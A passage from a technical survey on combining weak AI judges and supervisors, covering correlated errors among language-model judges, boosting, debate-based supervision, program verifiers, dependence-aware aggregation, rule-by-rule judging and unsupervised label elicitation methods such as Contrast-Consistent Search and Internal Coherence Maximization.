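|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% | 84% |
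| 2 | no | no | yes | no | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | 75% | 84% |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | 50% | 84% |

The round begins with maximisation because the starting probabilities are already available. A judge's new reliability is the average probability of the answers that judge gave. A's first four answers each have a probability of 0.75 and the fifth has 0.5, so A's reliability is 3.5/5 = 0.70. B voted identically and also gets 0.70. C's reliability is (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.5)/5 = 0.50, and D's is also 0.50.

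The expectation step then applies the log-odds rule. C and D have a weight of zero, while A and B have 0.85 each. On question 5, the odds of "yes" are (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Majority voting would leave that question tied, but the model gives the answer chosen by A and B, who agreed with the majority on the other questions.

Another maximisation step raises A and B to 0.84 and lowers C and D to 0.43. Further steps eventually rate A and B as perfect, which five questions can't justify. Rozza and colleagues prevent this by keeping every reliability between 0.02 and 0.98. Expectation-maximisation can also settle on a solution that isn't the best fit, so they repeated the calculation from 25 starting points. When they used the judges' full distributions, their default start always reached the best solution found.

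Rozza and colleagues tested the method with nine language models of up to 3 billion parameters on school mathematics, science and other questions. The combined answers were 76.9% accurate, 2.0 percentage points above the best single model. Fitting the weights to correct answers instead gave no statistically significant advantage. Saad-Falcon and colleagues similarly estimate their judges' accuracy with less need for correct labels.

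Huang and colleagues combined their 52 programs with a latent-label model and reached an accuracy of 82.2%, which they report as 5.2% better than majority voting. Such an advantage may disappear once researchers train a classifier on the combined labels. Lang and colleagues, who analysed the film-review rule, cite evidence that most methods of combining rules don't significantly outperform majority voting after this training. This is probably because a classifier that treats similar reviews alike can correct scattered mistakes itself, which makes careful weighting partly redundant.

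### Correlated errors and shared bias

In the vote table, A and B always agreed, and the model counted this as evidence that both were reliable. But A and B could just as well be two versions of one model with the same bias toward long answers, in which case the second vote would add almost nothing.

A formula shows how much information correlated judges add. Suppose $n$ judges each score an item, every judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $r$. Adding up the variances and covariances gives the variance of the average error:

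$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

For independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The average of $n$ correlated judges is therefore as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r$ at 0.3, eleven judges carry as much information as 11/4 = 2.75 independent judges. A hundred are worth 3.26, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 1/0.3 = 3.33. The average correlation among the better evaluators in *STRIVE* was 0.49, which would limit even an unlimited panel to about two judges' worth.

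The formula applies to averages of scores. The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on which comparisons the shared errors occur in. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time in three-quarters of comparisons, but only 30% of the time in the remaining quarter, where the wrong answer is long and well organised. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall, as in Condorcet's example, and the judges' errors are independent within each kind of comparison.

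| Number of judges | Ordinary comparisons | Misleading comparisons | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Adding votes removes the judges' individual errors but not the bias they share, so a larger panel does worse on the misleading comparisons. Weighting the votes doesn't help, because all the judges are equally reliable. We also can't identify the misleading comparisons from the vote split, because a large panel favours the wrong answer by about 70 to 30 on those and the correct answer by about the same margin on the others.

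A latent-label model that assumes independence would also overestimate these judges' accuracy. Any two of them agree on 58% of comparisons of either kind. By the calculation used earlier for three judges, this agreement rate implies that each judge is right 70% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The model would then assign high confidence to a large panel's verdicts, including the quarter that are wrong.

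Detecting a bias that judges share requires information beyond their votes. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, warn that judges can agree because they all score answers higher for length, formatting or fluency. The researchers alter such features while trying to keep the answer's quality the same, measure how the scores change, and combine the scores in a way that is less sensitive to those features, though someone still has to think of the features to test. Rozza and colleagues also tried adding a "lure" to their model, a wrong answer that a whole group of judges may choose, but the researcher has to specify the group.

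*Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) contrasts this situation with mathematics and programming, where sampling a model many times works well because an automatic check can pick out the correct answers. Without such a check, selection has to rely on signals such as agreement and confidence. In *STRIVE*, all eleven evaluators got the same 5 of 30 items wrong, so no weighting of their votes could have corrected those items.

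### How boosting differs

Peng and colleagues cite boosting, an older way to build a strong predictor out of weak ones, as a precedent. In 1990, the computer scientist Robert Schapire proved that a method for training classifiers that are only slightly better than guessing can be turned into one that trains highly accurate classifiers. AdaBoost, the best-known version of boosting, trains classifiers in sequence, with each new one concentrating on the examples the previous ones got wrong.

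Suppose there are ten training examples with equal weight, and the first classifier gets three of them wrong. AdaBoost raises the weight of those three until they make up half of the total, so each now counts 2.33 times as much as one of the other seven. On the reweighted examples, the first classifier is no better than a coin toss. A second classifier can only beat chance by getting different examples right. In the final vote, a classifier with a weighted error rate of $\varepsilon$ has a weight of

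$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

which is half the log-odds weight derived above for independent judges.

Boosting pushes its classifiers to make different mistakes by giving more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. If all the classifiers so far share a bias, the examples they misclassify because of it keep gaining weight until a new classifier gets them right, provided the training method can produce one. A panel of zero-shot judges has no such mechanism, so the judges make different mistakes only if they happen to differ.

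AdaBoost needs correct labels to identify which examples a classifier got wrong. With weak labels, it would count every disagreement with the supervisor as a mistake, even when the classifier is right. If the supervisor's labels favour long, well-organised wrong answers, boosting would put more and more weight on those comparisons until the combined classifier chose the wrong answers too.

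## Systems that combine weak judges, and the errors the judges share

Boosting needs correct labels to make judges differ, so people who build panels without such labels vary the judges in other ways. They use models from different developers, give the judges different criteria, have a language model write many small checking programs, or show each judge a different debate. These methods change how the judges reach a verdict, but the judges may still be wrong about the same items.

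### Several weak models with one student

Cui and colleagues trained a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters on labels from five smaller models by different developers, including GPT-2 Large and TinyLlama. The supervisors trained on 5,000 science items with correct labels, then labelled another 5,000 for the student. For each item, a model had to decide whether a proposed answer was right. The supervisors' accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%, and the strong ceiling was 89.8%.

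The simplest way to use five labels is to average the student's loss across them. This amounts to training on the average label, so if three supervisors confidently label an example "yes" and two label it "no", the student trains towards a 60% probability of "yes". Cui and colleagues also tried FlyingSquid, a latent-label model that merges the five labels into one probability before training.

In their own Bayesian method, the student gives an amount of evidence for each answer instead of a probability. Evidence of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no" implies the same probability as 20 and 10, but less certainty. If a supervisor chooses answer $k$, the main part of the loss is

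$$\log \alpha_0 - \log \alpha_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the evidence for that answer and $\alpha_0$ is the total. This is ordinary cross-entropy in another form, since $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$ is the student's probability for $k$. What differs is an added penalty on evidence for answers that a label contradicts. When the supervisors disagree, both answers incur this penalty, so the student commits less strongly on disputed items.

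The table gives the student's accuracy, with and without the confidence loss from the original experiment.

| Supervision | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Five supervisors, averaged losses | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five supervisors, latent-label model | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian method | 83.1% | 86.6% |

Five supervisors were no better than the best one without the confidence loss. When it was added, the Bayesian method gained 2.3 percentage points over the best single supervisor, while repeated runs typically varied by less than one point. The gain looks larger in PGR, 0.828 against 0.714, partly because the single-supervisor student with the highest PGR was not the most accurate one. It had a weaker supervisor, and the same student accuracy gives a higher PGR when the supervisor is weaker.

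Adding supervisors can also make the results worse. With three of the five, averaging the losses gave 83.1%, a point less than the best of those three achieved alone. The drop was larger on a second task, picking out details such as restaurant names from requests to a home assistant. In one method, each supervisor proposed five outputs, and the one with the highest combined probability became the training target. The student's score fell from 70.4 out of 100 with three supervisors to 67.5 with five, slightly below the best supervisor's 68.0. The Bayesian student, which learned from all the labels separately, improved from 71.4 to 72.1.

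Cui and colleagues suspect that TinyLlama made the selected targets worse. It was the second-best supervisor on that task, so its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

They also argue that the supervisors complement each other well, because any two agreed on only about 75% of the science questions. But two models with the average accuracy of 71% would agree on just 59% of yes-or-no questions if their errors were independent. Agreement of 75% implies a correlation of about 0.39 between their errors. By the formula for correlated judges, the five supervisors carry about as much information as two independent ones.

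### Debates as a source of variety

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the strong model to help its own supervisors. Two copies of Qwen-14B debated whether a proposed answer was correct. The first argued for its assigned side, the second argued the opposite and listed flaws in the first argument, and the first replied. They then trained the weak supervisor, Qwen-7B, on the question, the answer and the debate transcript, with correct labels. They hoped the supervisor could learn from an untrusted model because an opponent would challenge each false claim.

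Long transcripts are hard for a small model to use, so Lang and colleagues trained four supervisors and averaged their predictions to make each weak label. In a "finetune ensemble", all four read the same transcript and differed only in the random settings used in training. In a "debate ensemble", each read a separately generated debate. The table shows the accuracy of the Qwen-14B student on three datasets.

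| Source of weak labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, no debate | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| One supervisor with a debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Four supervisors, same debate | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Four supervisors, different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

Training four supervisors on the same debate gave almost no improvement. Training them on different debates added 0.4 to 0.8 points, which supports the view that variety matters more than the number of judges. But four debates also contain more of the strong model's knowledge than one, which could explain some of the gain. Adding a fifth and sixth supervisor made little difference, and debates longer than three turns lowered accuracy.

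PGR makes these gains look dramatic because the gaps to recover were small. On SciQ, using different debates instead of the same one raised PGR from 53% to 76%, but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Lang and colleagues also report a PGR of 70% on a fourth dataset, of human preferences between AI replies. There the supervisor scored 48.8%, the student 50.2% and the ceiling model 50.8%, while guessing gives about 50%. None of these models had learned the task, so this PGR is no evidence for or against debate.

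The debaters and the student were copies of the same pretrained model. If that model has learned something false, neither debater is likely to challenge it, and generating more debates won't help.

### Different criteria for each judge

Asking each judge about something different gives variety with fewer resources. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that reason step by step about images. The model proposes several possible next steps, and three judges score each step from 0 to 1 without seeing each other's scores. One checks the step against the image, another checks its logic, and the third checks that it stays relevant to the question.

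Suppose one step gets scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and another gets 0.7 from every judge. Both average 0.7, but the first may contain a logical error that two of the judges were not looking for. *VERDICT* therefore adjusts each score towards the others and measures how much disagreement remains. The adjusted score of judge $i$ is

$$s_i^* = \frac{\bar{s}_{-i}^* + \lambda_i \hat{s}_i}{1+\lambda_i}$$

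where $\hat{s}_i$ is the judge's original score, $\bar{s}_{-i}^*$ is the average of the other judges' adjusted scores, and $\lambda_i$ sets how firmly the judge keeps to its original score. With the values that Sinha and colleagues chose for $\lambda$, the scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 become roughly 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77. A step passes if the adjusted scores average more than 0.6 and lie less than 0.1 from that average, on average. Here the two figures are 0.71 and 0.11, so the step fails, while the step with three scores of 0.7 passes.

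Sinha and colleagues say that the adjustment never changes the average score, but in this example the adjustment raises it from 0.70 to 0.71. The formula gives more weight to judges with a high $\lambda$. With the paper's settings, the image judge gets 40% of the weight in the adjusted average and the relevance judge gets 28%.

They report that, on six benchmarks, the method never did worse than the same model without verification and improved on it by up to 5.95%. It needs no training and can reject a step that a simple average would accept. It cannot catch a faulty step that all three judges approve.

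Judges may also fail to score each criterion separately. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) analysed several popular AI judges on the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto and found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria they scored. Some correlation is expected, because good replies tend to be good in several ways, but at 0.93 a judge is giving nearly the same overall score under different names, and averaging those scores adds very little information.

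### Programs as judges

Huang and colleagues combined 52 programs written by GPT-4o. Writing the programs cost five cents, and running them costs practically nothing. Using GPT-4o as the judge would have cost an estimated $184 to label one dataset of about 60,000 comparisons.

The accuracy of the combined verdicts rose steadily as programs were added, from about 59% with three programs to 82.2% with all 52, which beat majority voting. GPT-4 produced the labels in this dataset, so the 82.2% probably measures agreement with GPT-4 more than with people.

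The programs' advantage over voting did not make them better than an AI judge. Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on the programs' combined labels, and another copy on labels from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Across three training sets and several tests, the copy trained on the programs' labels scored higher in only 2 of 11 comparisons. On the JudgeLM dataset, it scored 72.8%, against 82.9% for the other copy. Its two wins were both on Chat Hard, a test that uses difficult comparisons between replies. In one of them, it scored 40.6% against 38.4%, so both copies did worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

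The programs were less affected by some biases than a Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters. When Huang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the programs' verdict stayed the same 86% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen. When they added unsupported references to an answer, it won 3% of the time with the programs and 81% with Qwen. Most of the programs don't reward references, so adding them hardly affects the score. But programs can have their own biases. Answers with gender-biased wording won 15% of the time with the programs and 5% with Qwen.

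Programs have a clearer advantage where language models judge badly. Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, had GPT-5.4 write programs that check room layouts and posters against a description. For a music practice room, a program might test whether the piano stands in a corner and whether each music stand faces its chair. GPT-5.4 wrote a separate plan for each program so that they would differ. A user marked about ten layouts as good or bad.

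Zhang and colleagues compared four ways to combine the programs' verdicts:

- Majority voting counts every program equally, leaving out those that abstain.
- Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fits weights to the ten labelled layouts.
- "Top-1" follows only the program that did best on those ten.
- Weaver, the system that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built for AI judges, also uses the programs' voting patterns on unlabelled layouts.

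All four had higher F1 scores than language models asked to judge the layouts directly, by up to a factor of seven. F1 is high only if the verifier finds most of the good layouts and accepts few bad ones. Weaver generally did best. With only ten labels, regression can easily assign the wrong weights and top-1 can choose the wrong program, but Weaver can also learn from hundreds of unlabelled votes.

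### Judges that err mostly in one direction

Zhang and colleagues had to change Weaver to make it work on layouts. Weaver normally removes verifiers that give nearly the same verdict every time, but this was not enough because most of the layouts were bad and many programs wrongly rejected the few good ones. The researchers therefore used the labelled layouts to remove such programs before combining the rest with Weaver.

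An invented example shows why wrongful rejections are so damaging. Suppose 10% of layouts are good, and nine independent verifiers each accept 40% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. Because each verifier is right only 40% of the time on good layouts, a majority vote accepts just 27% of them, fewer than a single verifier does. Overall accuracy hides this problem, since each verifier is right about 92% of the time across all layouts and so appears to satisfy Condorcet's condition easily.

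The votes still contain enough information to judge the layouts much more accurately. An acceptance is 20 times as likely for a good layout as for a bad one, while a rejection is only 1.6 times as likely for a bad layout as for a good one. By Bayes' rule, a layout with two acceptances out of nine is therefore more likely to be good than bad. A panel that uses this threshold accepts 93% of the good layouts and about 1% of the bad ones. Weaver can in principle find such a rule because it estimates separately how often each verifier accepts good items and how often it rejects bad ones. When few layouts are good, however, there is little data for estimating the first rate.

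AI judges often have the opposite fault. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that AI judges recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Majority voting helped only marginally. The paper proposes a minority veto, where a few objections are enough to reject an output. If nine independent judges had exactly those error rates, a majority would reject only 5% of the wrong outputs. Requiring two objections would reject 70% of them, along with 5% of the correct ones.

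These calculations all assume independent errors. If the same wrong output fools all nine judges, nobody objects and a veto can't help.

### How often AI judges share mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three main tasks, MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted their majority choice as correct.

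On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, close to the figure implied by Cui and colleagues' results with far smaller supervisors. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five of them were already equivalent to 1.96, so the last four added only 0.22.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
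| Equivalent number of independent judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Shortfall from independent voting, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

The last row compares the panel with a simulation in which every judge keeps its own error rates but votes independently. To account for differences in difficulty, the simulation makes judges less accurate on items that people disagreed about. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% when items were divided more finely by difficulty.

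All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and were right on 91% of them. If nine judges of this accuracy voted independently, a unanimous vote would almost never be wrong. No rule that accepts a unanimous vote can correct the 29 unanimous mistakes.

Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and fitting Dawid and Skene's latent-label model. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the shortfall, which on MNLI is about 2.4 points. Different prompts, more randomness and asking the judges to reason first did not remove the problem. It also appeared when the panel compared AI replies, where the panel was again worth only two judges.

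Some of the shared mistakes are debatable. Kohli took a third of the items from those with the most human disagreement, where the nine models may share a reading that slightly fewer people chose. The 0.39 figure may therefore not hold for tasks with clear answers. But people's errors on the same items were less correlated than the models' errors, so ambiguity alone can't explain the result.

It is also harder to tell in advance which judge will be best. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and finding this out required correct labels. A panel can be safer than a judge picked at random but still worse than the best one. Kohli cites earlier work by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges.

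Other studies point to widespread similarity between models. Kohli cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues state the consequence for supervision in the title of their 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Models learn from overlapping data, have similar architectures and often receive the same prompts from developers, so using judges from seven companies does little to make them less alike.

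### Discounting judges that agree too easily

In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) try to correct for shared errors by learning which judges tend to vote together. Suppose judges A, B and C are each right 70% of the time, but B always copies A. If A and B say "yes" and C says "no", ordinary weighted voting counts two votes against one and gives "yes" a probability of 70%. But there are only two independent opinions, one on each side, so the probability is 50%. A better rule would give A and B half the usual weight each.

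The method uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. Each judge has a tendency to vote "yes", and each pair of judges has a coupling, which is positive if they vote "yes" together more often than their individual tendencies explain. These numbers can depend on the correct answer. If $J_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, the log-odds of "yes" are

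$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the weight of a single vote, and $b_{jk}$ is the difference between a pair's coupling on items where "yes" is correct and on items where "no" is correct. In the simpler version of the method, the couplings are the same for both, so every $b_{jk}$ is zero and the result is a weighted vote whose weights take the correlations into account. Because A and B reinforce each other, a smaller weight for each is enough to account for how often they are right.

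The fuller version lets the couplings differ, so it can also learn from how the judges split. In an example that follows one of the paper's theorems, about 25% of a very large panel votes "yes" whenever the correct answer is "no". When the correct answer is "yes", the judges tend to vote together, so that 93% vote "yes" on 70% of these items and only 7% do on the other 30%. Each judge is better than chance, but ordinary vote counting gets that 30% wrong because it treats so few "yes" votes as strong evidence for "no". A rule that has learned this pattern can identify the near-unanimous "no" as a shared mistake, because the "yes" share is practically never 7% when "no" is correct.

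The method uses expectation-maximisation to fit the weights and couplings to the votes, so it needs no correct answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it with ten models as judges, including three Claude and three Llama models. The judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary of a news article is accurate.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Same couplings for both answers | Different couplings |
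|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, which describes this work for a wider audience, reports a 9% to 14% improvement over weighted voting. These are relative gains, equivalent to 7 to 10 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the simpler version, so discounting redundant agreement mattered more than learning separate patterns for "yes" and "no". The fuller version has more numbers to estimate and did slightly worse on summaries, the smallest dataset.

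Extra judges can improve this method's results even when they make majority voting worse. Balasubramanian and colleagues used only six judges in an earlier version of their study. On summaries, majority voting fell from 60% with six judges to 56% with ten, while the fuller version of their method rose from 68% to 80%. Other details may have changed between the two versions of the study, so the extra judges may not explain the whole difference.

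Kohli concluded that better aggregation can't overcome correlated errors, but the methods Kohli tested assume that judges' votes are independent once the correct answer is known. Balasubramanian and colleagues drop that assumption, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Kohli's conclusion. The estimate of two effective judges also applies to averages of the judges' scores, and a rule that uses the pattern of votes can extract more information. Still, the gains in the table are over voting, and in Kohli's tests a single judge often did better than the vote. A method that beats voting by eight points on one task might still do worse than the best single judge on another.

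The method learns only from the judges' votes, so it can still treat a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for long, polished answers, as a sign of correctness. A small set of items with reliable labels can expose this. Amazon Science also advises choosing judges that make different errors on the task, since mixing model families does not help if the errors stay the same.

### Judging rules together or one at a time

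Developers who train a model to follow a written set of rules often split the judgement into parts, which seems a natural way to make it easier. A judge checks a reply against individual rules, and the training reward combines the results. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that splitting a judgement this way can change the verdict.

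Researchers simplified 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Six judge models then assessed 500 exchanges between users and AI systems, once against each rule separately and once against the whole list. In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI said it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

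Depending on the judge, results changed by a statistically significant amount for between 65% and 79% of the rules, and the judge was nearly always more lenient when it checked a rule as part of the full list than when it checked the rule alone. The largest changes were often for rules about style, such as being warm or creative. But all six judges also found fewer violations of a rule against pursuing goals that nobody had assigned. In another of Liao and colleagues' examples, an AI told a user who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B classed this as a violation when it checked only the rule about illegal behaviour, but as safe advice when it checked the full list.

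Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on a whole list of rules differs from what its separate verdicts on each rule imply. Breaking any rule counts as breaking the list. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules, and on 40–80% with all 57.

Part of this increase could come from false alarms in the separate checks. If each of 57 independent checks wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time, 44% of acceptable replies would be flagged for at least one violation. Under the "any violation" rule, a single reported violation is enough to fail a reply, so each added check makes the test stricter. But this effect can't explain why judges changed their verdicts on the same individual rule.

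Liao and colleagues required judges to give a verdict on each of the 57 rules before the overall verdict, all in a single response. The overall verdict then matched the 57 verdicts almost perfectly, but it still differed from the verdicts the judges gave when they saw each rule separately. The problem is therefore not that judges lose track while adding up their verdicts. Requiring a verdict on every rule made three of the judges more consistent and two less so. Training a judge to be consistent worked better, as did rewriting the rules to make their relationships explicit.

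The experiment doesn't establish which verdict is right. Most of these rules have no agreed correct answer, and a judge that sees one rule alone may apply it too literally, which is one reason lawyers read the provisions of a statute in light of each other. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge could become perfectly consistent by being too lenient every time.

Splitting a panel's judgement by rule or criterion is therefore also a choice about how strict to be. Developers who train a model with separate checks and later test it against the full list may find fewer violations simply because the judge has become more lenient. Before relying on either method, they would need to compare both with careful human verdicts on the same exchanges, especially for rules meant to have no exceptions.

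## Labelling by coherence among a model's own judgements

Every panel described so far compares several judgements of the same item. Comparing judgements of different items can also reveal errors. If a model accepts both "17 + 25 = 42" and "17 + 25 = 32", we can tell that at least one verdict is wrong without knowing the sum. Some researchers use such relationships to label a whole dataset without an outside supervisor. They look for the most coherent set of labels, in which no labels contradict each other and each is easy to predict from the rest.

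### Contrast-Consistent Search

An early method of this kind reads a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and gives each statement a probability of being true. The probe never sees a correct answer. Its loss for one question is

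$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

where $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" statement. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe that always gave 50% would satisfy it, so the second term rewards rejecting one of the statements. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The method, called Contrast-Consistent Search, averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of Contrast-Consistent Search didn't fall. However, the loss separates the statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose the labelling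 of the groups that gave the higher accuracy, which requires correct answers.

A deeper problem is that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters. It would give the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 for even questions and 0 for odd ones, and give the "No" statement the opposite. Its loss would be zero, even though its outputs wouldn't depend on which answer is correct.

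The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the researchers tested whether it would. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to tell the two words apart, and their accuracy at judging whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompts instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned Alice's opinion.

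### Scoring a set of labels

Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, applies a more demanding test than agreement between a statement and its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, published it in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. The method scores a whole set of labels by how well a base model can guess each one from all the others. It puts every other item in the prompt with its current label, adds the item in question, and records the probability the model gives to that item's label. The sum of the logarithms is the mutual predictability of the set:

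$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\bigl(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other items and labels}\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is its label and $D$ is the labelled dataset. The full score subtracts a count of contradictions, $I(D)$:

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50, and the researchers sometimes lowered it to speed up the search.

Consider four arithmetic claims:

1. 17 + 25 = 42
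2. 17 + 25 = 32
3. 36 + 48 = 84
4. 36 + 48 = 74

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can claims 3 and 4. The table shows scores for four ways of labelling the claims, using invented probabilities.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Contradictory pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | −102.2 |
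| True, false, false, true | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | −252.6 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 2 | −14.3 |

The first row marks the correct sums, a pattern the model has learned well. The second row is just as regular, but each prompt ends with "I think this claim is", and a model trained on a lot of English text predicts "true" after a correct claim. ICM can therefore usually distinguish true claims from false ones where Contrast-Consistent Search can't. No simple rule explains the third row, so each label is hard to predict from the others.

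The last row gets the best score even though it is useless, because when every label is "true", the next one is easy to guess. The formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so the penalty is 4, which is too small to offset this. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score on real data also left many contradictions, so their search removes contradictions directly as well.

### How the search corrects mistakes

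Four claims have only 16 possible labellings, but each further claim doubles the number, so ICM can't try them all for a dataset of 2,000. It builds up a good set step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another item. It may already have a label, but the search favours unlabelled items that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
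3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by an amount $d$, accept it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on.

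The last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard way to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps.

Suppose the search on the four claims starts by giving random labels to claim 2, which is wrong, and claim 3, which is correct, and both labels happen to be "true". The search then picks claim 1, and the model rates "true" as more likely for it. That contradicts the label on claim 2, so the search compares the consistent ways to label the two claims. Labelling claim 1 "true" and claim 2 "false" fits best with the label on claim 3, because all three labels then match whether the sums are correct. The search therefore corrects its earlier label on claim 2. Claim 4 gets the label "false" in the same way.

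The search can recover from a worse start than this. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately.

### What ICM achieved

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with base models from the Llama 3.1 family. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges proposed answers. In Alpaca, it decides which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. In the fourth task, it decides which of two blog posts was written by a man. The table shows the model's accuracy on new items after training on each kind of label.

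| Task | Reference labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-Consistent Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Author gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

In the first three rows, the reference labels are correct answers, and ICM scored within about a point of training on them. In the Alpaca row, each reference label is one person's choice, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM's higher score in that row means that it predicted the majority view better than training on individual choices did.

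The blog-post task comes closest here to supervising a model that outperforms people. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time, compared with 80% for ICM. Training on the annotators' labels would have left much of the model's existing ability unused.

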